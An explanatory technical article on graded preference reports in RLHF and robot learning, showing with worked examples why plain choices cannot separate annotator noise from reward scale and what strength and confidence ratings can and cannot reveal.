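# Graded preference strength and confidence reports as a measure of comparison noise

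## What is a graded preference report, and what noise is it meant to measure?

A graded preference report records which of two options a person prefers, along with how much better that option is or how sure the person is of the choice. The options might be two chatbot answers or two robot motions. AI developers collect comparisons like these in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people's judgements, rather than a hand-written formula, define what a system should aim for. Developers usually use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each option a numerical score. Robotics researchers also use comparisons to fit a machine's behaviour to one user.

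Choices are noisy, in that a person may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A learner that weights all choices equally counts slips as much as firm judgements. Grades are attractive because they might show which choices are more reliable.

### One comparison, four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to roast a two-kilogram chicken. Answer A gives a time, an oven temperature and a way to check that the meat is done. Answer B gives only the time and temperature. An annotator, a paid or volunteer worker who compares answers, reads both.

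If the interface only lets the annotator choose between A and B, the annotator clicks A, and would have done the same if B had been gibberish. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) criticizes strict choices because they carry no information about how much better the winner is. If there is also an "about equal" button, the annotator might use it because most cooks know how to check a chicken. A click on A now carries a little more information, since the annotator chose not to call it a draw.

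The interface might instead collect a strength rating, which is an annotator's report of how much better one option is. Here that would probably be "slightly better". Or it might collect the choice and then a confidence rating, which is a report of how sure the annotator is that the choice is right. For example, the annotator might choose A and rate their confidence four out of five. The two ratings measure different things, although "slightly better" and "four out of five" look like two wordings of one answer. Explaining the difference requires a model of where choices come from.

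### Reward, gap and noise

In the standard model, a person assigns each option a number, its reward. The reward gap, written Δ, is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Someone who could read their own rewards perfectly would choose A whenever Δ was even slightly above zero.

People are less reliable than that, and the model handles it by adding error. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, the person perceives each option's value with a random disturbance on top and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing A has a simple form:

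P(A chosen) = σ(Δ/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper. It is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, in which the chance of picking an option from any set is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward divided by s. The noise scale s, also called the temperature, is the size of the random error in a choice, in reward units. Its inverse, β = 1/s, is called the rationality. When β is near zero, the person is about equally likely to pick either option, and when β is very large, they almost always pick the better one. Many accounts fix s at 1 and drop it from the formula. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes the probability as σ of the score difference alone and notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change this probability.

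With a noise scale of s = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of choosing A (odds of about 1.6 to 1), a gap of 1 gives 73% (about 2.7 to 1), and a gap of 3 gives 95% (about 20 to 1). If the noise scale doubles, a gap of 1 gives only 62%, so you can't tell from the choice frequency alone whether the gap is small or the judge is noisy.

The word "noise" covers several things. Wilde and colleagues list users who weigh features the robot does not know about, users whose rewards do not follow the assumed formula, and users who are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues add in their survey that rationality may vary with fatigue and question order. When a dataset pools many annotators, stable differences of taste can also look like noise, even if each person would answer the same question the same way every time.

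Some errors do not fit the formula. The survey describes a variant, used by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people follow the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Under that assumption, the figure for a gap of 3 drops from 95% to 91%, and no gap can raise it above 95%. The noise scale s describes confusion between options that seem close, so it poorly describes the errors of an annotator who has stopped reading.

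### Strength is about the gap, confidence about the gap relative to noise

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) define preference strength in *ResponseRank* as the size of the difference in utility, their word for reward. In the notation used here, strength depends on Δ, not on the noise scale.

It is less clear what a confidence report measures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the truly better option is σ(|Δ|/s), so an annotator with good self-knowledge would report more confidence as |Δ|/s grows. That is a plausible reading of the question "how sure are you?", but an annotator who clicks "very sure" may be reporting something else, such as a general trust in their own taste.

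Strength and confidence rise and fall together as long as s is constant across comparisons, but they diverge when some comparisons are harder to judge than others.

Suppose two chatbot answers are identical except that one misspells a word. The gap in quality is small, say 0.5, but hardly anyone who notices the mistake will prefer the misspelled version, so the noise scale might be 0.1. The ratio of gap to noise is then 5, so annotators will choose the better answer more than 99% of the time. An honest annotator reports "slightly better" and "very sure".

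In another example, two answers give the dose of a medicine for a child, one ten times the other. At least one is dangerously wrong, so the gap is large, say 3. But the annotator has no reference book and only vaguely remembers the right dose, so the noise scale might be 6. The ratio is 0.5, which gives 62%. An honest annotator would report "much better" and "very unsure". The dosage pair therefore ranks above the spelling pair by strength but below it by confidence.

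Researchers do not always keep preference strength and confidence apart. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare game controller vibrations and rate their confidence in each choice. Their model treats comparisons with low ratings as noisier. To check the algorithm before the human study, they simulated a user who always picks the better vibration and whose confidence is proportional to the difference in utility. This simulated confidence is a strength rating, and it cannot measure choice noise because the simulated user never errs. The simulation is an adequate test of convergence, but it does not test whether people's confidence tracks the noise in their choices.

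### The formats in use

Language-model developers mostly ask about preference strength, using verbal grades. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe two public NVIDIA datasets that use three grades of strength. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's earlier use of four grades for its chatbot models. An older OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), asked about confidence instead.

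| Source | What the person reports | Answers on offer | Tie allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2), Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | Direction and strength together | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either response, coded −3 to +3 with no 0; or "neither response is valid" | No |
| *Llama 2* | Choice, then strength | "Significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better/unsure" | No |
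| Wilde and colleagues | Direction and strength together | Slider from −1 to 1 | Yes, at 0 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Direction and confidence together | Nine-point scale | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choice, then confidence | 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure") | No |

Designers disagree most openly about ties. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues for allowing them. If a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to move, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, the best question in theory may be whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. No user can tell those speeds apart, and a forced answer would be nearly random, so the paper adds an "About Equal" option to the choice model. According to the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, learners commonly treat such an answer as a fifty-fifty preference, while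 a separate "incomparable" button removes the pair from the data.

The NVIDIA team instead left out the tie to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Lambert shows both a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, whose even number of steps leaves no midpoint for a tie.

HelpSteer annotators chose from six levels, −3 to +3 without 0, although the scale is often described as having seven. Three to five people rated each pair, the team kept the three ratings closest to one another, and the published score is their average, rounded to a whole number. Ratings of −1, −1 and +1 therefore produce a 0. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the samples scored 0, and the team dropped them from training. A 0 in this data means that annotators disagreed about which response was better, not that they saw no difference.

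The averaging affects the other levels too. A published 2 can come from three annotators who all said "better", or from two who said "slightly better" and one who said "much better". The score partly reflects how strong the preference felt and partly how much the annotators agreed, so an estimate of Δ based on it already includes some between-person noise.

Llama 2's lowest label has a different defect. "Negligibly better/unsure" combines strength with confidence, so an annotator who sees a tiny gap and an annotator stumped by the dosage question could both choose it. The label does pick out unpredictable choices. Meta's safety reward model agreed with the annotators' choices on 94.3% of the safety test pairs they had marked "significantly better", and on 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure". If the model had ranked every pair correctly and only annotator noise had caused the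 misses, the Bradley–Terry formula would put Δ/s at roughly 2.8 for the top label and 0.2 for the bottom one. These figures are rough, because the model surely made mistakes too. Even exact figures would give only the ratio, so they wouldn't show whether the bottom label reflects small gaps or hard judgements.

Other datasets use fewer steps. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, the same study infers a strength that annotators did not report by subtracting the overall scores they had given each response separately. It counts a difference of one point as slight and of two or more as significant. This method misses some preferences. Where two responses had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues found that annotators who compared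 them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

The robotics slider offers the finest scale. Wilde and colleagues define 1 as a strong preference for the first path, −1 as a strong preference for the second, and 0 as no preference. The slider moves in steps of a fixed size. Tiny steps make the answer nearly continuous, while a step of 1 leaves only three positions, making the slider equivalent to the choice with an "about equal" button.

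The OpenAI team calculated a separate confidence threshold for each labeler, rather than assuming that a point on their nine-point scale meant the same thing to everyone. They expected a labeler's judgements above that threshold to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. This ties a confidence rating to an observable rate of agreement, but it requires researchers to redo some of the comparisons.

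### What the second answer might add

Lambert reports that the most common practice is still to reduce ratings to chosen and rejected, which discards the grades developers often collect. Those grades can help with decisions under risk. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues imagine an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order. Preference strength also helps predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

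Grades might also reveal the noise itself. Suppose the chicken answers have a gap Δ of 0.5 and a noise scale s of 1, while the dosage answers have a gap of 3 and a noise scale of 6. Annotators would choose the better answer 62% of the time in both pairs, so choices alone would not distinguish them. Strength ratings would, because annotators would prefer the better chicken answer "slightly" and the better dosage answer "much" more. Since the choice rates are the same, the difference in gaps would imply that the dosage question is six times as noisy. If confidence ratings really follow Δ/s, a single rating would give that quantity without many repeated choices. Someone who gave both ratings would in principle also reveal the noise scale, since dividing Δ by Δ/s leaves s.

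Such a shortcut would be useful because, according to the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, estimating rationality in practice is an open challenge. The known method needs a calibration task in which the researchers already know the person's rewards, and most tasks don't come with one. But the arithmetic above used numbers, while annotators give words such as "slightly" and "much". These words help only if each annotator switches from one to the other at a consistent felt difference, called a cutpoint, and nobody observes cutpoints either. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that explicit strength reports take extra effort to collect and depend on how well people can judge their own preferences.

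## Why can plain choices not separate noise from reward scale?

An annotator with a reward gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1 chooses the better answer 73% of the time. So does an annotator with a gap of 3 and a noise scale of 3, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise scale, Δ/s. Multiplying every reward and the noise scale by the same positive number changes none of the choice probabilities.

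Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an irrational player with a lot at stake. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated model. Rationality is not identified from choices alone, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Bengs and Hüllermeier for this point.

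If the noise scale is the same in every comparison, choices still determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, which equals Δ/s in this model) are about 1 and 2, so the second gap is about twice the first. But the choices don't determine the absolute size of either gap.

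### More data, bigger models and vague priors

An estimated choice rate of 73% is rough after ten choices and very precise after a million, but even the precise estimate only shows that the reward gap Δ equals the noise scale s. Gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 fit equally well if s has the same value. Comparing more pairs adds more gaps, but we can only estimate each gap divided by the same unknown s.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows this with Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data constrain unknown quantities. If q is the probability of choosing A, and both Δ and β are unknown, one choice carries the information matrix

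q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The determinant is zero, because β² × Δ² equals (βΔ)². In practice this means that a choice constrains the product βΔ and nothing else. A million choices on the same pair multiply the matrix by a million and leave the determinant at zero.

More data does help settle which option is better. Xing derives a minimum number of independent choices needed to do so. When Δ/s is 0.5, as it was for both the chicken answers and the dosage answers, keeping the risk of picking the wrong winner to 5% takes at least 14 choices. When the ratio is 0.25, it takes at least 53. So doubling the noise or halving the gap roughly quadruples the minimum number of choices.

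A bigger reward model can represent more complicated rewards, but its size doesn't fix their scale, because a model that can produce one set of scores can also produce those scores tripled. Some reward models also predict the noise, giving each answer an average reward and a spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying both outputs by the same constant leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The size of a predicted spread therefore means little until something fixes the unit of reward.

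A prior, meaning a belief about the rewards before any data arrive, doesn't let plain choices separate noise from reward scale either. Two explanations that predict the same choices keep the relative odds that the prior gave them. If the prior contains no information about scale, the choices won't add any. If the prior gives more weight to reward gaps near 1, the final estimate will too, but this reflects the researcher's assumption rather than evidence from the choices.

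### Ways to fix the unit

The usual remedy is to set s = 1, which expresses rewards in units of noise. This is merely a convention if the noise is constant. If the noise varies, the learner treats extra noise as a smaller reward gap. It assigns the dosage pair a gap of 0.5, the same as the chicken pair, instead of 3. Fang and colleagues similarly criticize the Bradley–Terry model because it can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap.

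Another remedy is to constrain the rewards and estimate the noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use choices to infer the weight a user gives each of several measured qualities, such as the 29 they use for summaries of radiology reports. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Doubling every weight would break that rule, so choices can determine the temperature separately. The compared answers also have to differ in enough ways, because choices between answers of equal length carry no information about how much someone values brevity.

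This assumes that everyone has the same total amount of caring to distribute, so someone who cares only mildly about all of the qualities will look like someone who cares a lot and chooses erratically. Virk and colleagues similarly fix the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and work out what happens if the assumed size is wrong. If the true size is 5 and the researcher assumes 1, a true temperature of 2 is estimated as 0.4, but the relative weights are still right. In their simulations, the error in the relative weights stayed low even when the assumed size was a tenth of the true size or ten times it.

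A calibration task replaces the convention with a measurement of β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a reward to pursue, such as points for squares of particular colours in a grid, so β is the only unknown. This assumes that people can adopt someone else's goal, and that they're as noisy when pursuing it as when expressing their own preferences. In simulations, the fitted β was stable across goals for short-sighted people but varied more for people who were over-optimistic or over-pessimistic about outcomes.

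In perception experiments, the experimenter can know the size of the gap between the options. Xing reanalysed one in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, each person's fitted β can be interpreted on a known scale. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference on a simple task. Running the same analysis on chatbot answers would first require finding out how far apart the answers are in quality.

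Fang and colleagues instead add two yes/no labels for each single answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars sit at 0 and 2 on the reward scale, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, the answer's average reward must be 2 and its standard deviation 2. The distance between the bars sets the unit. In the experiments, other reward models and language-model judges supplied the labels, so the unit came from them. Other outside quantities can also set the unit. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses margins already stated in reward units.

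### Annotators who share one reward function

If several annotators have the same rewards, we can work out from their choices how noisy they are relative to one another. Suppose Ana and Ben share the same rewards and judge the same pair many times. Ana chooses A 88% of the time and Ben 73%, so their log-odds are 2 and 1. Log-odds are the reward gap divided by the noise scale, and the gap is the same for both, so Ben is twice as noisy as Ana. We still can't tell whether their noise scales are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses shared rewards in this way to estimate ratios of rationality without a calibration task.

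In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large pools of paid workers. Their algorithm estimates each worker's β from the current rewards, then re-estimates the rewards with more weight on reliable workers, and repeats. After each round, it shifts the rewards to average zero and rescales them to a standard size, adjusting every β to compensate. A worker who clicks at random should end up with a β near zero, and one who tends to pick the worse item gets a negative β.

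On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, the algorithm put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model that treats all workers alike. There was little room for improvement because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. On a smaller set of judgements about the difficulty of reading passages, the algorithm got 69.59% right, the plain model 68.04%, and an older method that also models reliability 70.02%.

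The advantage was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always favoured one side of the screen and some deliberately gave wrong answers. Even when these workers made up 44% of the pool, the algorithm and two closely related algorithms produced good rankings, while the performance of plain Bradley–Terry fell substantially. Relative noise is worth estimating when workers differ a lot and each does enough comparisons.

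Faces have a true age, so it's reasonable to assume that the workers share one scale. That assumption is less clearly right for chatbot answers. If most annotators like long answers and one consistently likes short ones, the algorithm will assign that person a low or negative β, treating a minority taste as incompetence.

### When the unit matters

The missing unit doesn't matter when a system only ranks options, because tripling all the rewards doesn't change which answer is best. It doesn't affect choices under risk either, since a gamble with a higher expected reward than a safe option still has the higher expected reward after tripling. The missing unit becomes a problem when reward is compared or combined with a quantity that has its own unit.

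In language-model training, that quantity is usually a penalty for drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective as reward minus a weight times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Many papers call the weight β, but we call it λ here because it has nothing to do with rationality. If a change in behaviour gains 1 unit of reward and adds 2 units of drift, and λ is 0.75, the net value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training should discourage the change. If we triple all the rewards, which would fit the annotators' choices equally well, the net value is 3 − 1.5 = +1.5, so training should encourage it.

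Developers can train a model without knowing the true unit of reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers normalise the reward model's outputs to keep training stable. They can then adjust λ until the results look right, but neither step measures how strong the annotators' preferences were.

The same problem arises when a robot weighs a user's reward against a cost, such as the electricity it uses, or when a system adds up the rewards of several people. Suppose one user prefers A by 3 with a noise scale of 3, and another prefers B by 2 with a noise scale of 1. Adding the true rewards favours A by 1. If the learner sets s = 1 for both users, the gaps become 1 and 2, and B wins by 1 because the second user's steadier choices give them more influence.

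Different kinds of feedback from one person also need a common unit. Ghosal and colleagues simulate someone who is very reliable at comparing two routes (β = 10) but poor at demonstrating one (β = 0.1). A robot that assumes β = 1 for both will give too much weight to the demonstrations and too little to the comparisons. It may also ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the right β to choose what to ask was particularly important in this simulation.

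### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

A wrong β would not affect rankings if it only rescaled the learned rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' learner could not rescale them because it had a fixed set of 1,000 candidate rewards. With fixed candidates, the assumed β determines how strongly each answer counts for or against a candidate.

Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 1 and the person picks the worse one by mistake. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27%. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives it 0.7%, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 gives it 45%, so the mistake barely changes its estimate. Underestimating β therefore makes learning more cautious. If the person never errs, however, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the learner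 assumes.

The 2022 experiments matched this reasoning. In simulated grid worlds, assuming β = 1 worked badly when people were much noisier than this implies, while fitting β from calibration data worked about as well as knowing the true value. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. A study with seven people found that fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to give, but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. With so few participants, the result is more useful as a check on the simulations than as an estimate of how noisy people are.

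Later work mostly agrees. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four levels of rationality in grid worlds, pairing each true value with each assumed value over 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating β again worked better than overestimating it, and deliberately underestimating it worked best when there was little data. The study used demonstrations rather than comparisons, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any particular setting of β for preference data.

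*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests overestimates of β only in the step that decides which conversations to send to which annotators. The method's performance stayed stable when the researchers added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the true values. This looks more reassuring about overestimates, but the test did not cover a learner that puts too much trust in the answers it receives.

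Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for individual comparisons. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and a formula converts that estimate into a β between 0 and 1. In tests where simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four, a chatbot trained with this adjustment chose biased answers less often than one trained without it. The researchers impose this discount from outside the choice data, which could not have supplied it.

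### Attention and habit

So far the ambiguity has spared the ranking. Xing shows that it need not, once β can vary between comparisons and people have default tendencies, such as clicking the first answer or the one in a familiar format. The log-odds of choosing A are then

η + βΔ

where η is the default tendency and β also reflects how much attention the comparison gets. A choice rate of 73% means that this sum is 1. Perhaps Δ = 1, β = 1 and there is no default. Perhaps the answers are equally good and η = 1. Or perhaps B is better, with Δ = −1 and β = 1, and a default of 2 towards A hides it. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. Without further restrictions, then, choices do not even identify which answer people would prefer on reflection.

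Uneven attention can also distort learned rewards when there are no defaults. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but struggle with the other two pairs. They might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so the majority is right for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model with one noise scale still ranks B above A, because it attributes B's large margin over C to a high reward for B and A's small margin over C to a low reward for A.

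This case is detectable from the choice rates, because they don't fit a single noise scale. If one scale applied to all three pairs, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C, and people would choose A over C about 92% of the time. Xing looked for mismatches of this kind in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbot answers. The mismatches accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side.

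The votes also pool many people and many questions, which could cause mismatches even if everyone paid full attention. Such a test can show that a single score per chatbot doesn't quite fit, but it can't show whether the cause is attention, habit or mixed tastes. Telling these apart takes information beyond the choices, such as how long people took to decide or how strong they said their preference was.

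## Can strength ratings separate noise from reward scale?

Strength ratings can show that one comparison is noisier than another if annotators apply the rating labels to both in the same way, but not how large the noise or the reward gap is in absolute terms. Both conclusions follow from the ordered logit model, a standard statistical model of ratings.

### From a felt difference to a label

In this model, an annotator who compares A with B feels a difference of

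Δ + s × ε

where ε is a random draw from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The annotator chooses A if the felt difference is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose the interface also asks whether the winner is "slightly better" or "strongly better". The annotator says "strongly" when the felt difference exceeds some cutpoint c in either direction. One cutpoint serves both directions because swapping the two answers should only reverse the rating.

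The probability that the annotator calls A strongly better is

σ((Δ − c)/s)

Setting c to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A. If we multiply Δ, s and c by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the probability stays the same. A rating scale with more labels has more cutpoints, but we can multiply those by ten as well. So ratings, like choices, don't determine the absolute scale.

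Strength ratings let us express both the noise, s, and the reward gap, Δ, in units of the width of the "slightly better" category. That label covers felt differences between 0 and c, so its width is c. The log-odds of choosing A are Δ/s, and the log-odds of calling A strongly better are (Δ − c)/s. Subtracting the second from the first gives c/s, the category's width relative to the noise.

### Two pairs with the same choice rate

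The two chicken answers had a gap of 0.5 and a noise scale of 1. Suppose two answers to a tax question have a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 2. Annotators choose A 62% of the time in both pairs, so the choices don't distinguish the pairs. The table gives the model's predicted ratings, first with a cutpoint of 1 for both pairs and then with a lower cutpoint for the chicken pair.

| Rating | Tax pair, c = 1 | Chicken pair, c = 1 | Chicken pair, c = 0.5 |
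|---|---|---|---|
| A strongly better | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| A slightly better | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| B strongly better | 27% | 18% | 27% |

With a shared cutpoint of 1, the tax pair gets more "strongly" ratings in both directions (77% in total, compared with 56% for the chicken pair), because larger noise produces more large felt differences. For the tax pair, the log-odds are 0.5 for choosing A and 0 for rating A strongly better. The difference, 0.5, is the cutpoint divided by the noise scale, so the noise scale is twice the cutpoint. For the chicken pair, the log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, so the difference is 1 and the noise scale equals the cutpoint. The tax pair is therefore twice as noisy as the chicken pair. Its reward gap is also twice as large, because both pairs have the same log-odds of choosing A.

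Suppose the chicken pair goes to an annotator who says "strongly" at a felt difference of only 0.5. The predicted ratings match those of the tax pair exactly. An analyst who assumed a shared cutpoint would conclude that this pair, too, had a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 2, when the annotator only says "strongly" more readily. Without a shared cutpoint, the extra detail in the ratings can't separate noise from reward.

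A scale with more grades allows a partial check. Suppose annotators move from "slightly" to "moderately" at 1 and from "moderately" to "strongly" at 3. If they share these cutpoints, the upper one is three times the lower one in every comparison, whatever the noise. A comparison with an estimated ratio of 1.5 would show that something in the model is wrong. But if an annotator halves both cutpoints, the ratio stays at 3, so the check misses this change, which looks like noise.

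### Shared cutpoints or shared rewards

Ana and Ben each judged the same pair many times, and Ana chose A 88% of the time and Ben 73%. Suppose Ana calls A strongly better in 73% of her judgements and Ben in 50% of his. The log-odds of choosing A and of calling it strongly better are then 2 and 1 for Ana, and 1 and 0 for Ben. The difference between the two log-odds is c/s, which is 1 for both annotators.

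If Ana and Ben have the same cutpoint, they are equally noisy, and Ana sees twice as large a gap between the answers as Ben does. If they have the same rewards instead, Ben is twice as noisy as Ana and needs twice as large a felt difference before he says "strongly". Both accounts fit all four percentages perfectly, so anyone comparing different people's noise from these ratings has to assume either that they share cutpoints or that they share rewards.

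People use rating scales differently. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models for people who use only some of the available labels, and models in which cutpoints vary from person to person but everyone values the options alike. Survey researchers use a related technique called anchoring vignettes, in which every respondent rates the same short description of a case. Differences between these ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

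An AI developer could do something similar by asking all annotators to rate a few reference pairs repeatedly. If everyone sees the same gap in a reference pair, each person's ratings show where their cutpoint lies relative to that gap, and the developer could use those cutpoints to interpret the person's other ratings. This works only if annotators agree about the reference pairs and each annotator uses the labels the same way on other pairs. For example, an annotator who uses "strongly" more freely on creative writing would still look noisier there.

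### Typewriter ribbons and exchange universities

The ordered logit model of comparisons long predates chatbots. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) applied it to a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale from strong preference for one ribbon, through "no preference", to strong preference for the other. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry when the scale has two labels, and to a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper that adds ties when it has three.

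Agresti set the noise scale to 1 and estimated a gap of 1.94 between the best and worst ribbons. The estimated cutpoints for a mild, moderate and strong preference were 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40. The model predicts that 39% of secretaries would strongly prefer the best ribbon to the worst, since σ(1.94 − 2.40) is 0.39. In the experiment, 12 of the 30 (40%) did.

These estimates also show that the steps on a verbal scale can be unequal. The "moderate" category is 1.57 wide, more than three times the width of the "mild" category, which is 0.46. Measured in widths of the moderate category, the noise scale is about 0.6 and the gap between the ribbons is about 1.2. The data provide no way to convert those widths into a unit that means something outside the experiment. In a version of the model with normally distributed noise, Agresti likewise reports the gap in relative terms, as about 1.1 standard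 deviations of the noise.

A good fit doesn't prove that people sort a felt difference with cutpoints. Agresti also fitted a model of the odds between neighbouring labels. Its misfit was 48.2, compared with 49.8 for the ordered logit, and chance alone would produce about 53. The data therefore do not favour either account of how the secretaries chose their ratings.

The noise in the ribbon data also includes differences of taste between the secretaries, because Agresti had only the totals for each pair. Ratings from the same person may also be correlated. In Agresti's example of 53 students who compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi, treating all the ratings as independent gives fairly good evidence that the students' preferences differed between the drinks (p = 0.02). Accounting for each student having rated all three pairs makes that evidence much weaker (p = 0.18). Estimating noise by asking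 the same annotator repeatedly has a similar problem, because people may remember their earlier answers.

The ribbon model uses one noise scale for every pair. Data in Cattelan's review show what can happen when we let that scale vary between pairs. Business students in Vienna said which of two universities they would prefer for a semester abroad, or that they had no preference. "No preference" works like the lowest grade on a strength scale, because it covers all felt differences between −c and c. Of 303 students, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 preferred Milan, 132 preferred Barcelona and 67 had no preference.

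In these counts, the log-odds of naming London are 0.46, which equals (Δ − c)/s, and the log-odds of naming Paris are −0.85, which equals (−Δ − c)/s. Adding the two removes Δ and gives c/s = 0.19. The same calculation for Milan and Barcelona gives 0.45. If the students used the same cutpoint for both pairs, the London–Paris comparison was about 2.4 times as noisy as the Milan–Barcelona comparison.

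That could be true, because students' tastes may differ more over London and Paris. But the counts fit equally well if the noise was the same and students needed a larger difference between Milan and Barcelona before they would name a favourite. Cattelan mentions models that allow for this, in which the cutpoints depend on the options compared.

### Cutpoints that move with the noise

So far, each annotator's cutpoint has been a fixed amount of reward. An annotator might instead say "strongly" when the felt difference is large compared with their own uncertainty. Their cutpoint is then some multiple k of the noise scale, and the probability that they call A strongly better is

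σ((Δ − ks)/s) = σ(Δ/s − k)

The rating is now in effect a confidence rating, since the noise scale appears only in the ratio Δ/s, which choices already measure. With k = 0.5, the cutpoint is 1 for the tax pair and 0.5 for the chicken pair, and annotators call A strongly better 50% of the time in both. More labels, more repetitions or more careful annotators would not separate Δ from s, because even a perfectly consistent annotator of this kind reveals only their ratio.

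The two kinds of annotator would rate the spelling pair very differently but the dosage pair similarly. The spelling pair had a gap of 0.5 and a noise scale of 0.1. An annotator with a fixed cutpoint of 1 would call the correctly spelled answer strongly better less than 1% of the time, while an annotator whose cutpoint is half the noise scale would do so 99% of the time. For the dosage pair, with a gap of 3 and a noise scale of 6, the figures are 58% and 50%. Pairs with an obvious but trivial difference are therefore useful for finding out which kind of cutpoint an annotator uses for "strongly".

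A more general test is whether any two pairs with the same choice rate get the same distribution of ratings, as they must if cutpoints are a fixed multiple of the noise. In that case, c/s must also be the same for every pair. It was 0.19 for the London-Paris pair and 0.45 for the Milan-Barcelona pair, so a constant multiple doesn't fit the Vienna data. This doesn't establish that the cutpoint was a fixed amount of reward, because it may have varied in some other way.

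The distinction affects how developers use ratings in training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* derives two training rules for chatbots, both of which turn a strength rating into a margin. The first rule measures the margin in reward units and the second in noise units. If "slightly better" is given a margin of 1 and the noise scale is 2, the reward gap has to exceed 1 under the first rule, whatever the noise, and 2 under the second.

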